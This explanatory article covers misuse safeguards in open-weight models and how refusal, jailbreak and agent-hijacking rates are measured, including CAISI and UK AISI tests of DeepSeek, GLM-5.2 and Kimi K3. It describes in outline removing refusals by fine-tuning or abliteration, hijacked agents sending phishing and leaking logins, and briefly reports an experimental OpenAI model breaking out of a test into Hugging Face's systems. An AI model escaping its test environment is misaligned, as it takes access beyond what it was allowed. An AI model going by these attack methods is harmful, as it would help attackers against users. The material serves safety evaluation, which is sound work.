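# Misuse safeguards in widely adopted open-weight AI models

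## Open-weight models, their safeguards and their spread

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", so that other people can run and change the model on their own machines. Chinese companies now publish many of the most popular ones, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu AI's GLM. American and European developers publish others. Like the chatbots that companies run on their own servers, most open-weight models have had some training to decline dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. However, people who download an open-weight model can change it to undo this training, and the developer can't monitor, filter or fix their copies as it could a chatbot on its own servers.

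### What a download contains

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a long series of calculations, and its weights are the numbers in those calculations that training has adjusted. Small models have fewer than a billion weights, while Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to The Wire China. Anyone with the file of weights, a program to carry out the calculations and the necessary hardware can put questions to the model without any contact with its maker.

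The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, describes several advantages of open weights. Users can keep sensitive data on their own devices, outside researchers can test the model for flaws, and people who could never afford to train such a system can adapt one to a minority language or to legal drafting, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. But nobody can recall weights once they are published. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, can delete its copy, which will deter casual users, but the copies on other people's disks remain. A developer who finds a flaw also can't make anyone install the corrected version.

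Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and training code, and some also restrict use, as Meta does in its licence for Llama models. These models are often called "open source", but the label is not quite right, because open-source software normally comes with a licence that places very few conditions on using or modifying it. Bengio and colleagues place the options on a scale from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code are all released with no restrictions on use. Between these, in order of increasing openness, are models available to the public through an app or a programming interface, models that customers can fine-tune on the provider's servers, and models with downloadable weights. The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, lists "open-weight" and "Open Source" AI separately. The distinction matters little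 for removing safeguards, which requires only the weights, but it matters more to outsiders who want to check what a developer left out of the training data and cannot see that data.

A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can filter, monitor and block use. Anthropic's Claude models are available to the public only in this way. But a model can be both hosted and open-weight. People who use DeepSeek's model on the company's website get whatever filters the company has put there, while others can run the same weights on their own hardware with no filters. The relevant comparison is therefore between a hosted model and a self-hosted copy, and a test result for one may not hold for the other.

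### The layers of protection

A developer or provider can try to stop misuse at roughly six points. The first two produce model-level safeguards, which are tendencies, trained into the weights, to refuse or avoid giving harmful help. The rest are system-level safeguards, which operate outside the model and do not come with the weights.

The earliest safeguard a developer can apply is data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of training so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider it particularly promising for open-weight models, and more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow kinds of behaviour. But filtering is laborious and error-prone, because the collections are huge and multilingual and because whether a text on virology is harmful depends on who is reading it and why.

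In the next stage, refusal training, human raters usually score the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer. If the raters prefer a polite refusal over bomb-making instructions, the model learns to refuse such requests. Developers then write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer what it would normally refuse, and train the model to withstand those as well. They can only train against attacks they have examples of, so, as Bengio and colleagues observe, attackers keep finding new ones. The trained model tends to refuse harmful requests, but it has no list of banned subjects to check, and it generally still has the knowledge it declines to share.

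The system prompt is an instruction that the provider's software adds to the start of every conversation. It may describe the product and list subjects the model should decline to discuss. Refusal training partly determines how well the model follows it, but the text is not part of the weights.

Classifiers are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that can block requests and answers. An input classifier checks the request before the main model receives it, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against misuse, though they need extra computing power and some attacks get through.

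Before users encounter any of these safeguards, they go through account checks, which range from an email address and a payment card to proof of identity for the more sensitive capabilities. Finally, the provider searches its records for signs of malicious use that can't be seen in any single message, as when a user splits a forbidden task into innocent-looking pieces and asks for each in a new conversation. It can then close the account.

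| Protection | Where it sits | What a person who holds the weights can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | In the weights, as missing knowledge | Try to teach the model the missing material, or supply it in the prompt |
| Refusal training | In the weights, as a tendency | Find a jailbreak, fine-tune the model or edit the weights |
| System prompt | In the provider's software, as text | Write another, or none |
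| Input and output classifiers | On the provider's servers | Leave them out |
| Account checks | At the provider's sign-up | Nothing needed: there is no account |
| Monitoring | In the provider's records | Nothing needed: the provider sees no traffic |

A well-meaning operator can rebuild the system-level protections around a downloaded model. A bank that runs Qwen for its clerks, for example, may well filter more strictly than any public chatbot. These protections matter most for agents, AI systems that can open files, run code and act without a person approving each step. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, whom Hall interviewed for *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026), argues that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an agent receives and the isolated environment in which it works. But the operator of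 a self-hosted copy controls that system, and a malicious operator will leave the protections out.

### One request by two routes

Suppose a man asks a hosted model to write ransomware, a program that locks a company's files until the company pays. He must first open an account, which he may be unable to do if the provider has barred him before. An input classifier then checks his request. It would probably block a plain request but might pass one presented as an exercise for a computer security course. The request then goes to the model, which has a system prompt forbidding help with malicious software and may refuse. If he gets past the refusal with a jailbreak, an output classifier still checks the finished code, which does the same thing however he phrased the request. If all these safeguards fail, the provider still has a record of the exchange. It can find that record a week later,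 close the account and adjust its classifiers to stop others from using the same trick.

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model and runs it himself faces no account check by the developer and no classifier that reads his requests or the model's answers, and he writes the system prompt. The refusal training is still in the weights, so a well-trained model will decline a plain harmful request just as it would on the developer's servers. But he can try a thousand phrasings overnight without anyone noticing, or fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. He can also use abliteration, which edits the weights directly to suppress refusals without ordinary retraining, or look for a copy that someone else has already altered. After that, only a gap in the model's knowledge might stop him. Such a gap is less likely if he wants malicious code, because a developer can leave out much of virology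 and still have a useful product, but can hardly leave out programming.

Someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model faces some practical obstacles. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but can do less. Hardware can be rented, but the company renting it out might notice the misuse. Bengio and colleagues also accept that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards, but they are concerned about the few who are highly motivated.

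Safeguards meant to stop attackers may also hinder the people investigating attacks, so not every refusal is a success. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. Hall relates that Hugging Face's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

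### The main families and their makers

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models share its name. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks and made Chinese open models famous abroad. The technology group Alibaba makes Qwen, which comes in a very wide range of sizes. Kimi's developer, the start-up Moonshot AI, kept its models mostly closed until 2025, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*. Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, develops GLM and released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. That month, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, described Kimi K3 as the world's largest open model by parameter count.

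OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025, its first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Google's open-weight family is Gemma, and the French company Mistral names its models after itself. Meta long led the field with Llama and returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones.

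Labelling a model by country is harder than this list suggests. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with over 100 billion parameters were Chinese models that American developers had fine-tuned, compressed, converted or fitted to particular chips. This finding comes from an August 2026 Hugging Face report, as summarised by 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"*.

### Promotion by China and the United States

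On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called on countries "to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, centres for applying AI in cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and other regional bodies, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Zheng (2026), in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, reads the emphasis on "open source" and "inclusive AI" as an argument for Beijing's own vision of global governance.

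Webster warns against taking the line as a blanket endorsement. In the second of his four points, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control. Webster says the government has not settled how to balance openness and security. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and he infers that officials did not think the risk unacceptable because they allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. Open release spreads Chinese technology, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and helps start-ups that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. The government could still change its approach, and has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

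The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source and open-weight models because they could become world standards in business and research, which would give them geostrategic value. It leaves developers to decide whether to publish their models. The plan also calls for exporting the whole American "stack", from chips to models and applications, to allies and partners. According to NIST's announcement *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the plan directs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, the US standards institute, to test the leading Chinese models and publish its findings. In the same announcement, the US commerce secretary called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The government that runs these tests also promotes American AI products, which is a reason to examine the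 methods, though not to disbelieve the results.

### How widely people use them

The largest download figure in circulation is for Alibaba's Qwen models, which Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported at over 3 billion in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures are not directly comparable. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from a Chinese trade-promotion body, describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, whereas the Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face in 2026. Qwen's Hugging Face count for 2026 is about 2.045 billion, which is still nearly five times Google's and nine times Meta's.

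Download counts don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, and Diario TI, in *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*, notes that one person or automated process can generate many requests, none of which proves that anyone used the model. Most downloads are also of small models, rather than the powerful ones that worry governments. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, Wallstreetcn reports. Downloads are more useful for showing trends. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models by region, found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads by August 2025. Hugging Face (2026), in the spring edition of *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, put the Chinese share of the past year's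 downloads at 41%.

Derivative models are a stronger sign of use, because someone has altered a model and published the result. Alibaba claims over 300,000 for Qwen. Hugging Face's own count in August, quoted by Constellation Research, was 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. About 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives were being added each day. Many derivatives are only compressed copies for smaller machines, but each is a separate file, and the original developer cannot control whether its safeguards are intact.

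The evidence on business use is thinner. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many models, measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Seven of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited by Hall. This ranking covers paid and free traffic through one intermediary, and excludes direct contracts with the big providers and all self-hosted copies. The Open Source Initiative, citing the same Mozilla report, gives open models 20% of usage by tokens but 4% of revenue. Mozilla also drew on a survey of 1,494 developers, and Carey writes in *Mozilla Report* (2026) that firms still struggle to get open models into production. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee judged that American businesses already use Chinese models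 widely, but that much of this use is hard to trace because a model can have a new name inside another company's product. A criminal's private copy would be even harder to trace, and none of these measures would identify it as criminal use.

### Two questions about refusals

Testers measure how well a model refuses at release by its refusal rate, the share of test requests that it declines, or by an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack gets the forbidden behaviour, as judged by a stated grader. They also test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in data that an AI agent reads so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both test Chinese open-weight models. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious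 requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

Once other people hold a model's weights, how long its refusals last depends on its tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights. Refusing reliably in tests does not imply tamper resistance, since a model might decline every harmful request in a government laboratory and comply with all of them after a little fine-tuning.

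## How refusal and jailbreak resistance are measured

A safeguard test sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it helps with. The tester chooses the requests, the version of the model, the computer it runs on, how many times to try each request, and whether to disguise the requests with a jailbreak. A grader, either a person or another AI model, then decides whether each answer counts as harmful help, and the tester turns those verdicts into a score. Several of these choices can change the score by tens of percentage points, so two tests of the same model can produce very different scores even if neither tester made a mistake.

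### The basic scores

If a tester sends each of n harmful requests to a model, then

refusal rate = (number of requests the model declines) ÷ n

attack success rate = (number of requests on which the attack succeeds, according to the grader) ÷ n

The refusal rate and the attack success rate don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can also give an answer that is too vague or off-topic to help anyone. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate counts goals, not attacks. If a tester disguises one request in fifty ways and one disguise works, the study may record one success out of one, where a reader would expect one out of fifty. They say comparing that rate with one from single attempts is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year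 survival under another.

### What a headline figure may refer to

The simplest measure is how often a model refuses harmful requests that are stated plainly. This rate is a fair guide to how the model responds when users don't try to get around its safeguards, but not to how it responds to jailbreaks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models with and without five jailbreak methods and found that the safety rankings changed substantially. Llama models, which had looked robust under direct requests, complied at least several times as often when jailbroken, while some attacks on Claude models succeeded less often than the direct requests had. CAISI's figure of 94% for DeepSeek applies to jailbroken requests and doesn't show how often the model would answer the same requests stated plainly.

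In agentic tests, the tester gives the model tools and a task, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, without mentioning any malicious purpose. A model that detects bad intentions mainly from how people describe them may well comply. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, reports that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. Whether it should have refused those tasks is debatable, because security researchers do the same work to find out how serious a flaw is.

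None of these results shows that the answers were useful. A model may comply with a request but give only generalities, or give detailed instructions that don't work. Testers can measure detail by checking an answer against a list of facts it should contain, but they need an expert or an experiment to measure correctness.

### Choosing the requests

Some requests labelled harmful in published test sets aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests from an earlier study and found questions about how to succeed on adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The earlier study reported success rates of 31% to 52% on the full set without any jailbreak, which would be alarming if the requests had been dangerous.

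Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took more care over this in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of hosted models by the research group FAR.AI. Half of their 360 requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half state no aim but ask for technical information that has little use except to cause harm. Two outside experts rated each request in this second half. They still disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about biology, because many of the materials and procedures in those two areas also have ordinary industrial uses.

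Test sets also become less reliable once they are public, because developers can train their models against the requests and jailbreaks, and a good score may then show only that the developer has seen the test. CAISI keeps its safeguard questions private, and FAR.AI plans to revise its attacks periodically. AdvBench, an early set, came with a grader that only searched answers for stock phrases. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, standardised more of the procedure, including the length of the answers and the attacker's access to the model. StrongREJECT, from the same year, drew attention to the quality of the answers that jailbreaks produce. Later sets such as AILuminate, AIR-Bench and *ForesightSafety Bench* cover a wider range of subjects. The older sets are still useful for checking graders, because people have labelled many of the answers by hand. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*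 (2026), which proposes a new grading method, compares graders with the human labels from StrongREJECT and HarmBench.

### Repeated attempts and the best of many attacks

A model usually has some randomness in its answers, so a request that fails once may succeed later. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose that number because, in one well-known study, researchers gave their own method 392 attempts per request and a rival method one, then concluded from scores of 89% and 31% that theirs was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also put plain requests to an older Llama model 50 times each and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In another study, the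 best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

Real attempts are not fully independent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. The formula would give almost 100% if every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt. But the tasks differed, and repeated attempts add little on a task where the attack rarely succeeds. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately for this reason, and because a hijacked agent that sends a harmless email matters less than one that steals a user's files.

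Trying many jailbreaks can also raise the measured success rate, even if each one rarely works. Suppose a tester tries 30 jailbreaks on each of 30 harmful requests, and each jailbreak has an independent 5% chance of working on any request. If the tester counts a success whenever at least one jailbreak works on a request, the expected score is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

If the tester reports only the best of the 30 jailbreaks, luck inflates the score. Each jailbreak works on an average of 1.5 of the 30 requests, but the luckiest will work on a little over four, for an average score of about 14%. It is no better than the other 29, so its expected score on 30 new requests is 5%.

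The same model, tested against the same jailbreaks, can have a measured attack success rate of 79%, 14% or 5%. The 79% is a reasonable estimate for an attacker who has a private copy of the model, can try every jailbreak and can recognize a good answer. The 5% is right for someone who uses a single known jailbreak on a new request. The 14% doesn't describe any attacker's chances, because the tester chose the jailbreak and scored it on the same requests. This error is smaller when one jailbreak is much better than the others, since the tester is then finding a real difference. It matters most for models that resist well, where the measured rate can be almost three times the true rate.

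To keep luck from inflating the measured success rate, testers can choose attacks on one set of requests and score them on another. CAISI did this in its hijacking tests of GLM-5.2, though it does not state which requests it used to choose the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model. Timm and colleagues first tried 1,500 jailbreaks on eight requests in each subject, then retested any that worked on at least half of them on 24 new requests. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 5% has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of passing the first round, so one among 1,500 could easily pass by luck, but it would have almost no chance of passing the second.

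A model can still look vulnerable when attacks are tested on tasks that weren't used to develop them. CAISI and UK AISI staff wrote new hijacking attacks for one Claude model using some of the tasks in a test, then tried them on the rest. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack.

Small samples add uncertainty even when the tester has avoided all these errors. The standard error of a rate p from n requests is

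√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

which is about 5.5 percentage points for a rate of 10% and 30 requests. If a model helps with 3 requests out of 30, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%, using the Wilson interval, a 95% range that works better than the usual one for small samples. A test of this size can't reliably distinguish it from a model that helps with 6.

### One message or several

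In a single-turn attack, the attacker sends only one message. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker builds up to the forbidden request over several messages, perhaps starting with harmless questions about the same subject, so that no single message looks alarming. A model can do well on single-turn tests and badly on multi-turn ones. Some multi-turn tests use follow-up messages written in advance, while others let the attacker change course after each reply. Timm and colleagues allowed only fixed follow-ups, because searching for a new attack against each model would have taken too many resources across so many requests. A good result on their test therefore means that a model resists widely available attacks that take few resources, which is why they call the standard a minimum.

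### Graders and their errors

People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have a language model grade them. It will miss some harmful answers and flag some harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers and found that their automated graders agreed with the labels 89% of the time. The graders caught 76.4% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes. At those rates, a true attack success rate of 50% would be measured as about 39%, and the measured rate would still be 2.3% if every attack failed.

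Grader errors can change how models rank because they often depend on a model's style. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if two systems both give in to attacks half the time, a grader that is 80% accurate on each could still measure rates of 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which the ranking reversed. A rule-based grader put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based grader put it at 64% and 36%. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that attack success rates differed by about 30% between two graders on small DeepSeek and Qwen models.

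A grader can agree with most human labels and still be useless. In a small pilot described in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model grading safety risk agreed with the human labels in 72.2% of cases but recognised none of the 11 risky ones. Answering "no risk" every time would have achieved 79.6% agreement. Testers should therefore report missed attacks and false alarms separately, as Timm and colleagues do.

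Partial refusals cause many of the disagreements. A model may decline to explain how to make a poison and then describe the symptoms of poisoning and where to get help. In a check of 500 answers in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, the grader wrongly marked 43 as unsafe. All 43 were clear refusals followed by harmless information. Researchers also define refusal differently. Under the labelling rules in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), an answer that seems helpful but withholds the essential information is a refusal. The grader in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) does not count a refusal followed by general information about the topic, and the one in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) treated answers that directed users to support services as engagement with the request. Claude models got low refusal rates on that test,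 although their answers did not comply with the harmful requests.

### Whether the answer is any use

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to check the answers without having to judge bomb instructions. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology, then used jailbreaks to get round the refusals and marked the results. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

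jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

Some jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, but others that were about as good at getting an answer reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. An attack success rate would not have shown this difference. A plausible explanation is that a model has less capacity left for a hard problem when it must also interpret an elaborately disguised prompt.

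This offers less reassurance with newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, an Anthropic study of its own models, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort. These results came from multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, the loss was about 40%, so jailbreaks may still interfere with longer work. The study did not test open-weight models.

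Most safeguard tests don't measure whether answers are correct. Timm and colleagues required answers to be specific enough for an expert to check, but did not have experts check them. CAISI's biology test assesses compliance and detail, but not accuracy. Even a correct answer may give an attacker little more than a web search would.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate and no users. Testers therefore also need to measure over-refusal, usually with requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, use two rates:

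over-refusal rate = (harmless requests refused) ÷ (all harmless requests)

harmful compliance rate = (harmful requests that get an unsafe answer) ÷ (all harmful requests)

One study tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts, including XSTest, which pairs safe requests with similar unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which has borderline requests that only look unsafe. The correlation between how often models refused harmless requests and how often they answered harmful ones was −0.03, or practically zero. One small model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests on OR-Bench and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. It seems to have reacted more to alarming words than to what people were asking for. Most of the models were small, some were several years old, and much of the material concerned offensive speech, so the result may not carry over to weapons or cyberattacks.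 The study's two graders agreed closely about over-refusal but differed a good deal about harmful compliance.

A yes-or-no count can also miss partial over-refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents a benchmark of 580 safe and unsafe prompts that distinguishes full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. It also presents a benchmark of longer conversations, which matter because an earlier message may make an odd-sounding request reasonable. Hugging Face's investigators, for instance, had a good reason to ask commercial models about malicious code, but those models' refusals would count in their favour on a test that included only harmful requests.

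### Testing a service and testing downloaded weights

On a company's service, a refusal may come from a filter or from the model itself. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, counts the two separately and attributes error messages and empty replies to the filter. A tester has to run a self-hosted copy to learn how it behaves. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without added filters and the American models with their developers' protections on, and it warns that the Chinese companies' services might give different results.

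Comparing hosted American models that have filters with self-hosted Chinese models that don't is sensible for someone choosing between them, because it tests what they would be using. But the difference in filters means the comparison doesn't show which developer trained its model better to refuse. To find that out, a tester would have to switch off the American filters or put equivalent ones around the Chinese models.

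Other settings also affect the results. The system prompt can include an instruction to be cautious, and Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering. People often run compressed copies of large models to save memory, and these may not behave exactly like the original. Another tester can still check a result months later by using the same published weights and settings, whereas a company can change its hosted service at any time.

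Prompt-based tests don't cover what an attacker can do by changing a model's weights, so CAISI treats its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse those models.

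## US and UK government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM

The US government's CAISI tested the safeguards of open-weight models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later that month, jointly with the UK government's AISI. A common jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's models almost every time. GLM-5.2 resisted misuse better than the other Chinese models in its test, but both it and Kimi K3 still worked on software attacks when the request didn't mention a malicious purpose. The requests and attacks differed between evaluations, so the scores can't be combined into a single ranking.

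### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1, which performed best of the three on ordinary tasks. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these American models, only gpt-oss has open weights. According to NIST, the evaluation used 19 benchmarks, including private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen of the 19 measured performance, so safeguards were a fairly small part of the evaluation.

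CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to overtly malicious requests. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Even with only 30 requests per model, the gap is too wide to be the result of luck and ordinary grading errors.

But if the American companies had trained their models against this common jailbreak and DeepSeek hadn't, an attacker with a newer jailbreak might find a smaller gap. UK AISI's later work on GPT-5.5 supports taking that possibility seriously. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's expert testers found a single jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in multi-turn agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration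 problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. The 8% is therefore a guide to what people can get from American models with a well-known jailbreak, and experts may get much more.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives different compliance rates for the DeepSeek evaluation, with 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The DeepSeek range leaves out R1-0528's 94%, so it may describe the other two DeepSeek models or particular kinds of request. TechRepublic also writes that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the companies' services. That can't be true of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4, because their developers don't publish the weights.

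CAISI also tested agent hijacking. The victim is often the agent's own user, such as someone who trusted it with an inbox, whereas a person who jailbreaks a model wants its help against others. CAISI had earlier experimented with hijacking tests on AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich that gives an agent simulated tools for office work, travel, Slack messages and banking.

Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and passed on users' login details. NIST announced the ratio without the underlying rates, which makes the danger hard to judge, since 12% compared with 1% and 96% compared with 8% are both twelvefold differences. If the figure compares average rates, the American models' average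 was at most about 8%, because R1-0528's rate can't exceed 100%.

### GLM-5.2 and harmful requests

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Z.ai had published no safeguard or hijacking results that CAISI could compare with its own.

CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face and ran them with Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt. It used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. To check the set-up, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, one in science and one in mathematics. This is good evidence that the compression hadn't damaged the model's abilities, but CAISI reports no similar check on the model's refusals.

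The safeguard tests covered four American models, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in their public versions with their companies' filters on. The Chinese models included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which, like GLM-5.2, had no added filters.

The cyber test had 30 single-message requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), sabotage and evading common defences. Much of this work can also be legitimate, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent the requests first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. CAISI shows the rates in a bar chart without percentages.

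Picking the best of 30 jailbreaks tends to inflate the score, so the method, if anything, made GLM-5.2 look less safe. CAISI doesn't report how often an attacker would succeed by trying all 30 on every request.

CAISI also measured how detailed the answers were. It wrote a list of relevant keywords for each request and calculated the share that appeared in the answer. The best jailbreak tended to lower this share for GLM-5.2, so people who used it to get past the model's refusals often got less detailed answers.

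GLM-5.2 did much worse when CAISI gave it ten tasks with no stated bad intention, and it never refused. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In each task, the model tries to build the most powerful exploit it can for one flaw. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before the model or its filters stopped the work.

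Ten tasks is a small sample, and all ten concern the same software. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten. But GLM-5.2 is unlikely to refuse this kind of work often. CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when the user doesn't present the task as malicious.

The good result on the 30 requests is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a criminal doesn't have to state his purpose. The missing purpose may not explain the different results, though. The 30 requests called for a single written answer, while the ExploitBench tasks required the model to use tools over many steps, and a model may have had less training to refuse in that setting. CAISI would have to run the same agentic tasks with an openly criminal purpose to distinguish the two explanations.

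In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. Its answers also had more relevant detail than the American models' answers, though jailbreaks often made them less detailed, as in the cyber test. CAISI calls these questions "sensitive" rather than "malicious", its term for the cyber requests, and a student or vaccine researcher could ask them. CAISI reports no matching set of harmless biology questions, so it is unclear whether the American models and their filters are better at distinguishing dangerous questions from harmless ones or just refuse more biology questions.

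### GLM-5.2 and hijacking

CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark, to test whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent working with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It paired each of four malicious tasks with each of three places to hide the instructions, giving 12 combinations. For each combination and model, CAISI chose the strongest of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and scored it on another. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

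CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five independent runs. That may be why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models.

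A model that resists all 31 known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. In a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The number of successes differed sharply between models, and the more capable ones were not always harder to hijack.

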